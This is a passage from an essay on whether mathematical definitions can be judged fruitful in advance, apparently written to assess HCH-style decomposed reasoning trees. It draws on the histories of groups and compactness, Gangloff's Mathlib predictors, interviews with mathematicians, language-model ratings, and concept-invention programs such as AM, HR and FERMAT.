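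Few people took up Cayley's definition of a group. *The development of group theory*, an article in the MacTutor history of mathematics archive, describes his papers as so far ahead of their time that they had little impact, although he had already realised that groups also arise from matrices and from quaternions (an extension of the complex numbers). The historian Hans Wussing, quoted in the Mathematical Association of America's review of his book *The Genesis of the Abstract Group Concept*, explains that while permutation groups were the only groups under investigation, nobody had any interest in generalising the concept, or any reason to.

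A subtask test in 1854 would have scored Cayley's abstract definition of a group slightly below zero, in line with his contemporaries' view of it. The definition lets people prove a theorem once instead of separately for each kind of group. When permutation groups are the only kind being studied, it saves no work and still takes time to learn. Even in principle, every finite group is a copy of some permutation group, because each element *g* rearranges the elements by sending *x* to *gx*.

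Neumann (1999) explains in *What Groups Were* how this changed in the last decades of the century. Mathematicians found structures that behaved like permutation groups in geometry, number theory and analysis. They also needed quotient groups, which treat whole collections of elements as single elements and are awkward to describe as permutations. Leopold Kronecker wrote down abstract rules for a finite, commutative system in 1870 because he needed them in number theory, but he didn't use the word "group". Heinrich Weber published a general definition of finite groups in 1882 and extended it to infinite ones in 1896.

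The 1854 test set lacked the right kinds of group, but that was not the only obstacle to seeing the definition's worth. Nicholson (1993), in *Otto Holder and the development of group theory and Galois theory*, found that the abstraction of group theory in the 1870s and 1880s led to deeper insights into Galois's theory of equations, where permutation groups had first proved their worth. So Cayley's contemporaries already had some of the problems on which the abstract concept eventually helped. But they lacked the techniques that later mathematicians built on the concept, and a helper in 1854 would have lacked them too.

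Expertise in group theory did not guarantee a better judgment of the abstract definition either. Camille Jordan wrote the major treatise on permutation groups, but Neumann says Jordan never seems to have become comfortable with abstract groups. William Burnside, a leading group theorist, still defined groups as sets of operations in 1897, after Weber had published a clearer definition.

Cayley's wording was also faulty, which makes it harder to say that people misjudged his definition. If the set may be infinite, the positive whole numbers under multiplication satisfy the definition, even though 2 has no inverse among them. Neumann thinks Cayley had finite sets in mind, for which inverses follow automatically. But he points out that if the symbols stand for operations, as they seem to, the definition is hardly more general than the permutation groups it was supposed to replace. MacTutor's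 *The abstract group concept*, based on notes from one of Neumann's lectures, says more bluntly that Cayley "overreached himself". A node checking the definition in 1854 could have found these faults, and might have rejected a good idea because of a poor draft.

### Compactness

Cayley's contemporaries ignored a definition that later mattered. With compactness, the opposite happened, and a whole field adopted a definition that later mathematicians replaced.

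Karl Weierstrass had proved that a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval reaches a maximum. As Raman-Sundström (2010), in *A pedagogical history of compactness*, recounts, Maurice Fréchet wanted to extend this theorem to more abstract spaces, and in 1904 he introduced the word "compact" for spaces with the property it requires. Two ways of expressing the property competed:

- Every infinite set of points in the space clusters around at least one point of the space.
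- Whenever a collection of open sets (regions without their edges) covers the space, finitely many of them already cover it.

The clustering and covering definitions of compactness are equivalent in any space with a distance between points. Felix Hausdorff used the clustering definition in 1914, and it remained standard while the study of abstract spaces grew rapidly in the 1920s. Pavel Alexandroff and Pavel Urysohn stated the covering definition for spaces without a distance, and that definition is what "compact" means today.

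Raman-Sundström shows that the two tests differ with an example from the ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. Take the space of all ordinals that have only countably many ordinals before them. Every infinite set of these ordinals clusters around one of them, so the space passes the clustering test. Cover the space with the sets "everything below α", one for each α in it. The union of any finite number of these sets is just the largest of them, which leaves out its own α and everything after it. No finite number of the sets therefore covers the space, so it fails the covering test.

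A tree that ran a subtask test in 1906 would have used spaces with a distance and found no disagreement between the versions. It might have selected the clustering version because it was easier to picture, and that choice would have been fine for those problems. The covering version was also within reach. Émile Borel had proved a result about covering intervals in 1894, and Jacques Hadamard, Fréchet's adviser, had suggested in 1905 that Fréchet think in terms of neighbourhoods.

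### Did these verdicts need an overview?

Frege and Carnap both left open which consequences make a definition fruitful. Tappenden answers that they must be significant, and that a consequence can be significant because it helps answer a "why?" question. He doesn't claim this is the only kind of significance, but philosophers understand explanation better than the other kinds. The Legendre symbol is fruitful in this sense because it belongs to a theory that explains why *p* being a square modulo *q* has anything to do with *q* being a square modulo *p*.

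Tappenden also argues that whether a definition is natural is a mathematical question. Mathematicians settled the status of the Legendre symbol by proving theorems about it, not by consulting their taste. He borrows from the *Port-Royal Logic*, a seventeenth-century textbook, the principle that defining well depends much more on knowledge of the subject than on the rules of logic.

This seems to support the sceptic who thinks judging needs an overview. Tappenden's case for the Legendre symbol relies on two centuries of work and on connections between fields as different as elementary arithmetic and complex analysis. He also warns that generalising is much harder than replacing constants with variables. Every function is a special case of many broader ones, most of them uninteresting. A tree used in 1798 to generalise the symbol would have produced many candidates, with little basis for choosing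 among them.

But nobody had the relevant overview in 1798, because most of the subject didn't exist yet. Gauss probably came closest. He called quadratic reciprocity the fundamental theorem and kept looking for new proofs of it because he expected them to lead further, a judgment that Hilbert's list confirmed about a century later. But in 1808 he also wrote that the existing proofs came from sources "much too remote" and that nobody had found a natural one. Many number theorists now consider a proof based on dividing the circle into equal parts especially natural, whereas Gauss, who had used that approach himself, preferred a more direct argument. Tappenden suspects he might have changed his mind if he had seen the later research.

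Mathematicians' current overview of the field grew out of work on narrower problems. Gauss wanted a law for fourth powers, and Kronecker needed rules for one construction in number theory. This is evidence that people can make progress in judging a field's definitions before anyone sees the whole field. It is weaker evidence that an HCH tree could do the same, because these mathematicians worked for decades, read each other's papers and carried ideas from one problem to the next, while a node keeps no memory after its hour ends.

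Helpers in a tree could still use some of the methods mathematicians used. Euler found quadratic reciprocity by looking for patterns in examples, and Tappenden treats the success of predictions based on such patterns as a sign that the properties involved are natural. For instance, 5 is a square modulo 11, 19, 29, 31 and 41, but not modulo 3, 7, 13, 17 or 23. One helper could guess that this depends on the last digit of the prime, and others could check the guess on the next thousand primes. A definition could then be scored by the true patterns it helps people find, even if they can't prove them yet. This wouldn't catch every bad definition, because "prime or has exactly forty-one digits" would produce the same successful predictions as "prime" on any number small enough to check by hand.

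We could also ask the tree's helpers to find a setting where two rival definitions disagree. That task requires only the definitions and some ingenuity, and it might have turned up Z[√−5] or the ordinals without waiting for a problem to lead there. But somebody would then have to decide whether mathematicians should care about the new setting. For primes, people answered that question by doing number theory in such systems for decades.

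### The definitions nobody remembers

All these cases share a bias, because historians mostly write about definitions that survived. Even Cayley's attempt is well known only because the abstract group later became important.

Suppose mathematicians introduce 1,000 definitions, of which 50 prove fruitful, and 45 of those 50 would have passed a subtask test when they were new. A historian who studies the 50 will find that the test was right 90% of the time. But to judge a new definition in a tree, we need to know how often definitions that pass turn out to be fruitful. If 200 of the 950 forgotten definitions would also have passed, the rate is 45 out of 245, or about 18%. If only 20 would have passed, it is 45 out of 65, or about 69%. We can't learn from histories of successful concepts which of these rates is closer to the truth.

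Failed definitions are hard to study because they leave few traces. Raman-Sundström opens with the mathematician Robin Hartshorne's remark that modern mathematics tends to obliterate its history, since each new school rewrites the foundations in its own language. She does mention Frigyes Riesz's 1907 axioms for topology, which were based on limit points and didn't lead to a fruitful line of research. But his work contained a concept essentially the same as the ultrafilter, which mathematicians later used to give another definition of compactness, so his proposal is hard to classify as a success or a failure.

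People also forget their reasons. Late in life, Fréchet said he had completely forgotten why he chose the word "compact" and could only guess. Hindsight can also bias a reconstruction of what a test would have shown in 1798 or 1854, because anyone who does it now already knows which problems turned out to matter and may include them without noticing. A fairer study would take every definition published in a given year, including the forgotten ones, and have people score them using only the problems of that time, before learning what became of them.

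## What mathematicians' own choices show about judging definitions in advance

Historians write little about definitions that never caught on, but a formal library keeps many definitions that no historian would write about. Mathlib, the Lean library that Aksenov and colleagues measured, has tens of thousands of small working definitions alongside the famous ones, and its contributors mark those they consider most important. Gangloff's preprint *What makes a theorem interesting?* (November 2026) uses these marks, and similar ones for theorems, to study how much of an entry's importance is visible before other people use it.

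### The main definitions of a library

Each Mathlib file covers one topic. Contributors describe its contents at the top, often under headings such as "Main results" and "Main definitions", and maintainers review the description. Of the 43,306 Mathlib definitions written by hand, 2,735 (about 6%) appear in a list of main definitions.

Gangloff tried to predict which ones from features that a computer can measure. A Lean definition has a type, which gives the kind of object, and a value, which is the expression that defines it. For "*n* is prime", the type is "property of natural numbers" and the value is the condition on divisors. Some features are available as soon as somebody has written the definition down:

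- the size of the type and the value, and the number of arguments
- how improbable the wording is according to a language model
- how much the definition differs from earlier entries
- the length of the longest chain of earlier entries beneath it
- how widely the entries it uses directly are spread over different subfields

Other features describe later usage, such as how many entries use the definition and how many subfields those entries come from. One measures how much text the library saves. If *u* later proofs use a theorem whose statement has length *s* and whose proof has length *p*, then stating and proving it once instead of repeating its proof each time saves (*u* − 1)*p* − *s*. For a definition, *s* is the length of its type and *p* is the length of its value.

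Gangloff scored each definition by a weighted sum of its features and tested the score on files that were not used to choose the weights. The measure of success is AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a definition from a list of main definitions above an unlisted one from the same subfield. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

For comparison, Gangloff also asked a language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, how significant working mathematicians would consider each entry.

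### Recognising theorems and recognising definitions

| Predictor | Main theorems | Main definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Features available in advance | 0.783 | 0.609 |
| Later usage | 0.581 | 0.677 |
| Both together | 0.783 | 0.682 |
| Language-model judge | 0.759 | 0.549 |

Features available in advance predict well for theorems, and adding later usage does not improve the prediction. High-scoring theorems tend to have proofs that are long relative to their statements, depend on a long chain of earlier results and draw on several subfields. For definitions, later usage is the better predictor, and adding the features available in advance barely improves the prediction.

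Gangloff also applied the weights for theorems unchanged to definitions, and the AUROC was only 0.522. Usage has almost no weight for theorems (0.02) but dominates for definitions (0.69), and the weights for novelty and spread over subfields change sign.

None of these scores would help much in choosing definitions. Suppose a subfield has 1,000 definitions, 63 of which are main definitions, and the scores of the main definitions and the rest follow bell curves of the same width. A random selection of 100 would contain about six main definitions. The 100 with the best scores in advance would contain about 11, and the 100 with the best usage scores about 15.

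In a second test, Gangloff took 7,577 definitions already in Mathlib on 1 July 2024 and counted how often each name appeared then and about two years later. Gangloff tried to predict which definitions would be among the 10% most used and which among the 10% whose use had grown most. When the prediction already included use in 2024, adding the features available in advance changed the first result by −0.002 and the second by at most 0.013, which could be chance. Gangloff concludes that the form of a definition does not predict its use.

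But many of these definitions had already been in use for some time by July 2024. If short definitions catch on faster, for example, they would already have had high counts by then, and knowing their length would add nothing. The test therefore shows that form adds little to a record of use, but not how well form predicts the future use of a definition that has no record yet. One could measure that by scoring definitions on the day they enter the library and counting their uses two years later.

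### Is hindsight necessary?

Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they enable, and that judging the value of definitions, but not of theorems, requires hindsight. The first claim fits the history of the Legendre symbol and Cayley's groups, but the second is stronger than the evidence supports.

The features available in advance describe a definition's form and ancestry, but not what anyone could do with it. "*n* is prime" and "*n* is prime or has exactly forty-one digits" have the same type and almost the same ancestors. The chessboard colouring and the useless colouring by rows differ by a single addition. A score built from such features will rate the two definitions in each pair almost equally, however much past data we use to set the weights. Gangloff accepts that better features might predict more.

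The language-model judge was also weak. It was a 2024 model that had to answer with a single digit, without working anything out first. Its scale ran from "a routine technical lemma" to "a famous landmark theorem", and Gangloff describes no separate scale for definitions. Gangloff mentions that by 2026 Anthropic's model Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in eleven days, largely on its own. A judge with that ability could prove a few things with a definition before rating it. But a larger model alone might not be enough, since a 70-billion-parameter model from the same year gave theorems very similar ratings.

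The label is also flawed because a main definition is one that matters to its file, and the file may be about something minor. Gangloff could compare the main theorems with theorems on curated lists and theorems with names, and found that the groups barely overlap, but had only the one label for definitions.

Contributors probably write most of these lists when they write the file, before other files can use its definitions, so they are judging without hindsight about Mathlib. But Mathlib covers mostly undergraduate and classical graduate mathematics, so a contributor who lists the definition of a group as important has more than a century of hindsight from its use elsewhere. Because the label mixes foresight about Mathlib with hindsight about mathematics, it doesn't show whether people can recognise a good definition that is new to mathematics.

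Usage is far from a full account of importance. Ranking by usage has an AUROC of 0.677, which means it places the listed definition below the unlisted one in about a third of pairs. Some of its success is also almost automatic, because the theorems in a file tend to use the definition the file is about.

A subtask test gives a definition to someone with a problem to solve, which none of Gangloff's predictors involves. The test therefore quickly produces some of the use that a library takes years to accumulate. Gangloff suggests that a program that explores mathematics could do something similar by keeping a new definition provisionally, using it to state and prove results, and then judging it by this use. The preprint doesn't test this suggestion.

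Gangloff ran a relevant experiment with lemmas, giving 8,539 theorems to an automated prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which made 32 attempts at each. The prover solved 13.2% of them without help and 22.8% when given up to three lemmas from the real proof as hints. The solve rate rose from 7.3% to 15.9% for theorems that mathematicians had singled out, and from 30.7% to 41.3% for random ones. These gains were too similar to help predict which theorems were important.

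Such results could instead be grouped by hint to see which hints save the most work. With definitions in place of lemmas, this would be a subtask test. Testing 200 definitions on 100 theorems each, with 32 attempts per theorem with the definition and 32 without, would take 1.28 million attempts, a little under five times as many as Gangloff's prover made without hints. The experimenter would have to choose the theorems without checking which proofs use the definition, because no such proofs exist yet when a tree evaluates a new definition. Theorems that mention the definition would also have to be rewritten in the old vocabulary for the attempts made without it.

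### Judging a definition by its theorems

If definitions are valuable because of the theorems they lead to, and good theorems are recognisable in advance, helpers in a tree could judge a definition in two steps. Some would use it to prove whatever they could, and others would score the resulting theorems. Together they might make some of the judgments of importance that a sceptic expects only a person with an overview to make.

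Several of Gangloff's findings about theorems support this idea. The features available in advance predict which theorems are on curated lists (0.833) and which have names (0.830) even better than they predict which are the main results of files. A single set of weights for all three groups keeps 91% to 99% of the above-chance success that each group's own weights achieve. Separate weights for each subfield, such as algebra or probability, did no better than common ones, and did slightly worse for main results. So a node could rate a theorem from an unfamiliar subfield without first learning what people in that subfield prefer, at least as far as these features capture those preferences.

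Citations are harder to predict for research papers. Gangloff collected 20,144 papers from 2010 to 2018 and tried to predict which of a paper's theorems and lemmas later papers would cite. The features and the language-model judge together scored 0.601. The authors' own choices about which results to state in the introduction and which to call theorems or lemmas scored 0.625. Authors understand their paper as a whole, yet their choices predicted citations only slightly better than a score that ignored those choices. Part of this small lead may exist because stating a result in the introduction gets it cited, since many readers look only there.

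A bad definition can also produce theorems that look good. For example, a definition covering numbers that are prime or have exactly forty-one digits gives clumsy versions of theorems about primes. To test whether the features distinguish real theorems from such near copies, Gangloff had a language model write variants of 1,467 theorems, including special cases, weaker versions and generalisations, and kept only those an automated prover could prove. Using features of the theorem itself, the score ranked the real theorem first in 33% of the groups, compared with 34% for the language-model judge and 21% expected by chance.

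Even this small success didn't carry over to new kinds of variant. Gangloff chose the weights without special cases, then tested them on special cases. With argument counts removed because they reveal how a variant was made, the score ranked the real theorem higher only 16% of the time.

A second score, which also used the text that comes before the theorem in its file, ranked the real theorem first in 55% of the groups. But contributors write that text to lead up to a theorem they have already chosen, so the score partly relied on the choice it was meant to predict, and a tree judging a new definition has no such text.

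A tree that scored theorems one at a time would therefore probably rate a padded definition almost as highly as a good one. It would do better to compare rival definitions directly, by what each makes it possible to prove. Gangloff recommends the same kind of comparison for choosing between variants of a theorem.

### What mathematicians say about preferring a definition

Coumans and Consoli (2023) interviewed thirteen research mathematicians for *Definitions in practice*, recruiting them mainly through Dutch universities. All had doctorates, and their fields ranged from mathematical logic to statistics. Most of the video interviews lasted a little over an hour. The interviewer asked for examples of good and bad definitions, and asked how the mathematicians had arrived at their own definitions and why they might prefer one of several equivalent ones. Coumans and Consoli then sorted the answers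 by theme.

One common answer was that the better definition depends on what you want to do. A mathematician who works on algorithms in algebra gave the example of the tensor product, a way of combining two vector spaces into a larger one. A concrete definition is better for calculating with matrices, and an abstract one is better for proving general statements. The result of a subtask test would also depend on the task, favouring the concrete definition for calculations and the abstract one for general theorems.

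Others valued definitions that are easy to understand. One person, who thinks in images, liked a definition because it produced a clear picture and disliked an equivalent one because the picture was "way less clear".

Some mathematicians gave reasons about the foundations of mathematics. A set theorist preferred to define primes as numbers with exactly two divisors, because one can list a number's divisors and check, while the definition in terms of products refers to infinitely many products. Another mathematician preferred the covering definition of compactness to one based on sequences, since sequences involve the natural numbers. A node could check such properties from the text of a definition alone, but they are a poor guide to fruitfulness. Number theorists used the word "prime" for the product property because of what they could prove with it, and the set theorist's objection played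 no part in that choice.

The same set theorist described finding a concept by trial and error: "one just tries it and then you prove things about it". If the result is inelegant, you change the definition a little and continue. Mathematicians can judge a definition this way before anyone else has used it, without knowing what others will do with it. *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries* (2025) gives similar advice to people who write formal libraries. They should pick a definition, start working with it and expect to revise it, because it is hard to recognise which properties it needs without experimenting. The paper adds that arranging definitions into a hierarchy takes a strong understanding of the mathematics, which a node with an hour may not have.

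Some of the mathematicians also predicted how widely their definitions would spread. A number theorist called one of her own "rather local" and didn't expect it to become as useful as the definition of a vector space. (Coumans and Consoli refer to every participant as "she", regardless of gender.) It would be useful to check these predictions, but the interviews included no follow-up on whether they came true.

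A definition's success also depends on things that have little to do with mathematics. A logician spent an afternoon searching library dictionaries for the right name, and believes the name helped the concept catch on. The set theorist pointed out that people can refer to a concept more easily once it has a name, and so notice it more. A count of later uses, like Gangloff's, therefore partly measures how well people named and presented a definition.

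Coumans and Consoli don't claim that their thirteen interviewees represent mathematicians in general, and they warn that the interviews show how people experience making definitions, which may differ from how they make them. There is some evidence of a similar difference in how people understand new definitions. Parameswaran (2010), in *Expert Mathematicians' Approach to Understanding Definitions*, concluded that examples play the predominant role when research mathematicians try to understand a new definition. In the pilot study *How Do Mathematicians Make Sense of Definitions?*, researchers interviewed university mathematicians and then watched them work on a definition task. How much the mathematicians emphasized examples when describing their methods differed noticeably from what they did. A subtask test doesn't rely on such descriptions, because it involves watching helpers use the definition.

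### Ratings by people and by language models

One could also ask experts to rate new definitions and check years later whether they were right. Gangloff mentions a 2026 survey in which Quaresma and Graziani asked experts what makes theorems in geometry interesting. The answers covered simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, beauty, and historical or educational relevance. That survey was about theorems, though, and experts might rate a definition as useful only after people had proved something with it.

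Experts' time is scarce, so a reasoning tree might use a language model's judgments instead. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) compared the ratings of twelve language models with those of people, using mathematical problems rather than definitions. They recruited 63 people with some college mathematics through a crowdsourcing website and collected 18 problems, mostly taken or adapted from American school competitions. Each person thought about ten problems for at least a minute each and rated how interesting and difficult each one was from 0 to 100.

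The models' ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings of interest, depending on the model. When Mishra and colleagues split the people into two random halves, one half's average ratings accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's. The best models therefore predicted people's average ratings about as well as other people did.

The models' ratings of interest seem to reflect something different from people's, though. For a typical person, ratings of difficulty accounted for 47% of the variation in ratings of interest. For the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, the figure was at least 90%. A judge that treats difficulty and interest as nearly the same could easily rate a complicated definition above a simple but more fruitful one.

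Most models' answers also varied much less than people's. Mishra and colleagues asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how important various reasons were for finding a problem interesting, such as a simple and elegant statement. The contestants used the whole scale for every reason, but most models gave only one or two different answers per reason, even when asked 50 times. This matters for a tree meant to average out errors by asking many copies of one model. Combining different models helped, and a group of four matched the spread of people's interest ratings about as well as another group of people did.

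Mishra and colleagues also had three of the models write new competition problems and asked a new group of people to rate them without telling them where the problems came from. People found many of these problems interesting, but the models could no longer predict which ones. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.34, accounting for about 11% of the variation, and even that could be due to chance. Models that had agreed well with people on the human-written problems did no better than the others. If an AI system proposes a definition for the tree, another model's opinion of it may be just as unreliable.

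## Programs that invent concepts and score them

Since the 1970s, researchers have written programs that invent mathematical concepts. Such a program can produce far more concepts than it has time to study, so its author has to write a rule for choosing which ones deserve attention. An HCH tree would need a similar rule. For each program, we can therefore ask what its score is based on, whether many workers could calculate it in pieces, and how much of it came from people who already knew the mathematics.

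### AM and its rules of interest

Lenat's doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), described a program of the same name that explored elementary mathematics without a fixed goal. It started with 115 concepts about sets and lists, such as union and equality, but no numbers. Each concept had about 25 slots for details such as its definition, examples and worth, and most were empty. About 250 hand-written rules suggested tasks, created new concepts and estimated how interesting they were. AM kept a list of suggested tasks with the reasons for each, and always carried out the task with the best reasons.

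One rule, for any function whose outputs can be ordered, is to study the inputs that give extreme outputs. For the function that maps a number to its divisors, these are the numbers with very few or very many divisors.

In the run that Lenat describes in most detail, AM had already derived multiplication and divisors. It then defined the sets of numbers with zero, one, two and three divisors, and looked for examples of each. It found no numbers with zero divisors and only the number 1 with one, so it lowered the worth of both concepts. It found many numbers with two divisors, which are the primes, and raised the worth of that concept. The numbers with three divisors all turned out to be squares of primes, which counted further in favour of the primes. About thirty tasks after defining the primes, AM conjectured that every number has exactly one factorisation into primes.

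AM scored the primes highly because they had a reasonable number of examples and an unexpected connection to another concept. Helpers in a tree could easily divide this work. One could list the numbers below 1,000 with three divisors, another could take their square roots, and a third could count the divisors of the results, all without being told why primes matter. But AM couldn't prove anything, so its score didn't measure whether a concept helped with a problem.

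Lenat estimated that AM created 25 winning concepts, 100 acceptable ones and 60 losing ones. He judged the concepts himself, with knowledge of number theory, and remarks in a footnote that "worthwhile" can only be judged in hindsight.

### How much Lenat had built in

Lenat gave every starting concept a worth, mostly between 100 and 600, and these numbers might have guided AM to its discoveries. To check, he started every concept at 200. AM made largely the same discoveries in the same order, but each took about three times as long. By the end, many of the worths were close to the values they reached in the original run. When he kept every concept's worth at 200 throughout, AM was about five times slower than in the original run, and the delay grew as the run went on.

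This is a good sign for the tree, because choosing weights was one of the jobs that seemed to need an overview. Uniform weights were good enough to start with, since AM corrected them as it worked. The choice of starting concepts mattered much more. When Lenat removed equality, AM never rederived it and never reached numbers, and instead explored varieties of lists and sets.

The rules are a more serious worry. Lenat suggests collecting them by analysing many past discoveries and writing a new rule whenever the existing ones can't explain a step. A rule written this way will tend to lead back to the discovery it came from. He also says he added some rules to fix specific problems. He writes that AM had no help from the user in its best run, but he also reports, in his summary of that run, that the user supplied methods for finding square roots and divisors.

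Some of AM's rules also worked in plane geometry, which counts in their favour. Lenat added concepts such as point, line, angle and triangle, but no new rules, and AM derived the congruence and similarity of triangles. However, he spent ten hours designing the set of concepts, and he knew geometry too.

In "AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology", Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that AM's techniques were somewhat obscure despite its impressive performance. This obscurity makes it hard for others to tell which part of the program was responsible for that performance.

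In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attributed much of AM's success to how it represented concepts. Each concept was a short program in Lisp, whose basic operations resemble those of elementary mathematics, so a small change to the program often produced another meaningful concept. In most other languages, a random change would usually produce nonsense. Lenat and Brown also thought AM stalled because it couldn't find powerful new rules for the fields it discovered. A tree of decomposed reasoning could stall in the same way if it carried its standards for what is interesting from one field into the next.

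### HR

At the end of the 1990s, Colton, Bundy and Walsh replaced most of this hand-written knowledge with eight general operations and a few short formulas, described in *Automatic Concept Formation in Pure Mathematics*. Their program, HR, stores each concept as a definition and a table of examples. In group theory, for instance, one table lists all triples of elements with *a* × *b* = *c*. Each operation changes the table and the definition together.

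HR reaches the concept of a commutative group, in which the order of multiplication never matters, in three steps:

1. It combines the table with a copy of itself and keeps the triples for which *a* × *b* = *c* and *b* × *a* = *c*.
2. It drops the column for *c*, which leaves the pairs (*a*, *b*) that commute.
3. It keeps the groups in which every pair appears.

HR gives a concept a higher score if its table is small, if it took few steps to construct, and if few other concepts sort the known groups the same way. The user sets the weight of each criterion. The user can also specify a way of sorting the groups, and HR then searches for concepts that reproduce it.

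For example, HR searched for a concept that distinguishes all groups with at most six elements. There are eight of these, if we count groups with the same structure as one. HR produced a function that counts the triples for which *a* × *b* = *c* and *b* × *c* = *a*. The counts are 1, 3, 4, 5, 8, 12, 16 and 18, so no two groups have the same count. Colton and colleagues were surprised that such a simple function could do this. Eight helpers in a tree could each count the triples for one group, and a ninth could compare the results. But the user set the goal of telling these groups apart.

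HR can also score a concept by the theorems about it. This is much like the two-step method that Gangloff's findings about theorems suggested. When two definitions have the same table, HR conjectures that they are equivalent. OTTER, an automatic prover, usually has ten seconds to prove each part of the conjecture. If it fails, another program, MACE, searches for a small counterexample. For example, when HR has only a few example groups, it conjectures that all groups are commutative, and MACE refutes this with a group of six elements.

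HR gives a conjecture points for surprise if its two definitions share little of their construction, and for difficulty if OTTER's proof is long. It then scores a concept by averaging the scores of the conjectures that involve it. Each proof and each comparison is a separate job, so a tree could divide up this scoring too. However, a conjecture that HR can neither prove nor refute gets zero for difficulty, although Colton and colleagues say that such conjectures are probably the most interesting. The score therefore favours concepts that suit a prover limited to ten seconds, just as a subtask test favours concepts that suit a helper limited to an hour.

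HR reinvented more than 50 well-known integer sequences. It also found nine of 20 definitions that Colton and colleagues took from a group theory textbook. Of the 11 it missed, seven required better handling of subgroups (groups inside other groups), and four involved concepts from other fields.

Perhaps HR's most interesting invention was the numbers that are divisible by the number of their divisors, which begin 1, 2, 8, 9, 12, 18, 24 and 36. Colton and colleagues thought the concept was new and named the numbers "refactorable", but later discovered that two mathematicians had defined them in 1990. Investigating HR's conjectures about these numbers led to a proof that the odd ones are all squares. Every divisor of an odd number is odd, so if the number of divisors is itself a divisor, it must be odd too, and only squares have an odd number of divisors.

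The theorem is short and a little surprising. It shows that people can prove something neat about refactorable numbers, but not that these numbers help with any existing problem.

### Agents that argue about examples

HR worked alone from one set of examples. In her 2007 doctoral thesis, Alison Pease had several copies of HR criticise each other. She based her model on the philosopher Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, in which an imaginary class discusses a formula about the corners, edges and faces of solid shapes. Whenever someone finds a shape that breaks the formula, the pupils argue about whether to change the theorem or the definition of the shapes it covers.

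In Pease's model, each agent forms conjectures from its own examples, and the other agents reply with counterexamples. The agents can then give up the conjecture, exclude the exceptions, or revise a definition so that it no longer covers the counterexample.

For example, suppose one agent has only the numbers from 1 to 10 and conjectures that a sum is always greater than either of the numbers added. Another agent, whose numbers include zero, replies that 5 + 0 = 5. The agents can restrict the conjecture to numbers other than zero, or they can decide that zero isn't a number.

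This is closer to an HCH tree than AM or HR is, because no agent sees all the examples, but together the agents find faults that none would have found alone. It also suggests that the top node could improve a subtask test by giving the helpers different examples, since the helpers in a tree are all copies of one person.

Choosing between repairs is harder. Deciding that zero isn't a number saves one dull conjecture but makes a lot of later arithmetic awkward. The agents could compare repairs by checking how many other conjectures each would break, and they could divide that work. But the result depends on which conjectures they already have, so a group that had only just started doing arithmetic might have no reason to keep zero.

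### FERMAT and a list of known answers

The users of AM and HR had some control over what counted as interesting. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, tried to have a computer find the scoring rule as well. They built an environment, FERMAT, in which a program develops a theory by choosing one action at a time. Nine kinds of action produce definitions:

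- *Exists* and *ForAll* put "there is" or "for all" in front of a variable.
- *Specialize* replaces a variable with a fixed value.
- *Match* requires certain variables to be equal.
- *Negate* forms the opposite of a concept.
- *Compose* combines definitions.
- *MapIterate* applies a function repeatedly.
- *Size* counts the inputs that satisfy a condition.
- *Constant* turns an example into a named constant.

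Applying *Exists* to "*y* = *x* × *z*", for example, gives "there is a *z* such that *y* = *x* × *z*", which means that *x* divides *y*.

Four other kinds of action produce conjectures that one definition implies another, that two definitions are equivalent, that nothing satisfies a definition, or that only the members of some finite set do. Tsoukalas and colleagues use the automatic prover Z3 to try to settle these conjectures in number theory. They wrote their own prover for finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements.

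The scorer is a short Python program that takes a concept and the current theory and returns a number. A fixed procedure uses these numbers to decide which concepts to develop. Tsoukalas and colleagues searched for a good scorer with a method they call EvoAbstract. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes new scorers by modifying the most successful ones so far, and each new scorer then guides FERMAT through several trial runs. After every eight rounds, the language model also looks for useful pieces of code in the best scorers and names them so that later scorers can reuse them. Without this naming step, the method is essentially FunSearch, an earlier method.

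FERMAT's success is measured by how many items it finds on a list of known concepts, conjectures and theorems. The number theory list has 180 items from an introductory book, and the list for a finite field with 27 elements has 67. The table shows the average number found in one-minute runs, starting from three different sets of concepts.

| Scorer | Zero, successor and equality | Basic arithmetic | Field with 27 elements |
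|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Five of HR's measures, weighted equally | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| Fewest construction steps | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Best of 64 programs by GPT-4o | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

The evolved scorers did clearly better than the fixed ones when starting from basic arithmetic or the finite field. From basic arithmetic, EvoAbstract's scorers found 24 items, only about 13% of the list but nearly three times as many as the best of HR's measures, which gives higher scores to concepts with fewer construction steps.

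Naming useful pieces of code made no clear difference. FunSearch did better from two of the three starting points, but the gaps were small compared with the variation among each method's four runs. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the named pieces helped early on for two of the starting points, but that the language model later had trouble producing anything different enough from them. If so, a group that adopts a definition because it quickly proves useful may later have trouble thinking without it.

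The list is the main reason for caution. FERMAT gives a reward of 1 for a new item on the list and 0 for anything else, so people who already knew which concepts had turned out to matter effectively trained the scorer. A fruitful concept that nobody had thought of before would earn 0, the same as a useless one. Because humans selected the list, the measure depends on their choices, although Gangloff describes it as one that a system learns from its own exploration, independently of what humans select.

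Such training could still be useful to a tree if the scorer also worked in fields without a list. One could test this by evolving a scorer on number theory and counting how many known concepts it finds in a field it wasn't evolved on. The results in the table can't settle this, because Tsoukalas and colleagues evolved the scorers separately for each starting point.

The evolved scorers use only quantities that a small worker can calculate without difficulty. One component compares the number of examples of a concept with the number of non-examples. Others measure how unusual the concept is, or how many different rules went into constructing it. For each of these, a worker needs only the concept and a few counts, which other workers can supply.

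But even the best scorers made mistakes that a mathematician would have noticed. They valued equality so highly that FERMAT kept producing redundant statements about it. FERMAT had a different problem with primality, which much of number theory depends on. By the time it reached the concept, the theory already contained so much that useful next steps involving primes were hard to pick out.

### Keeping a routine if it helps

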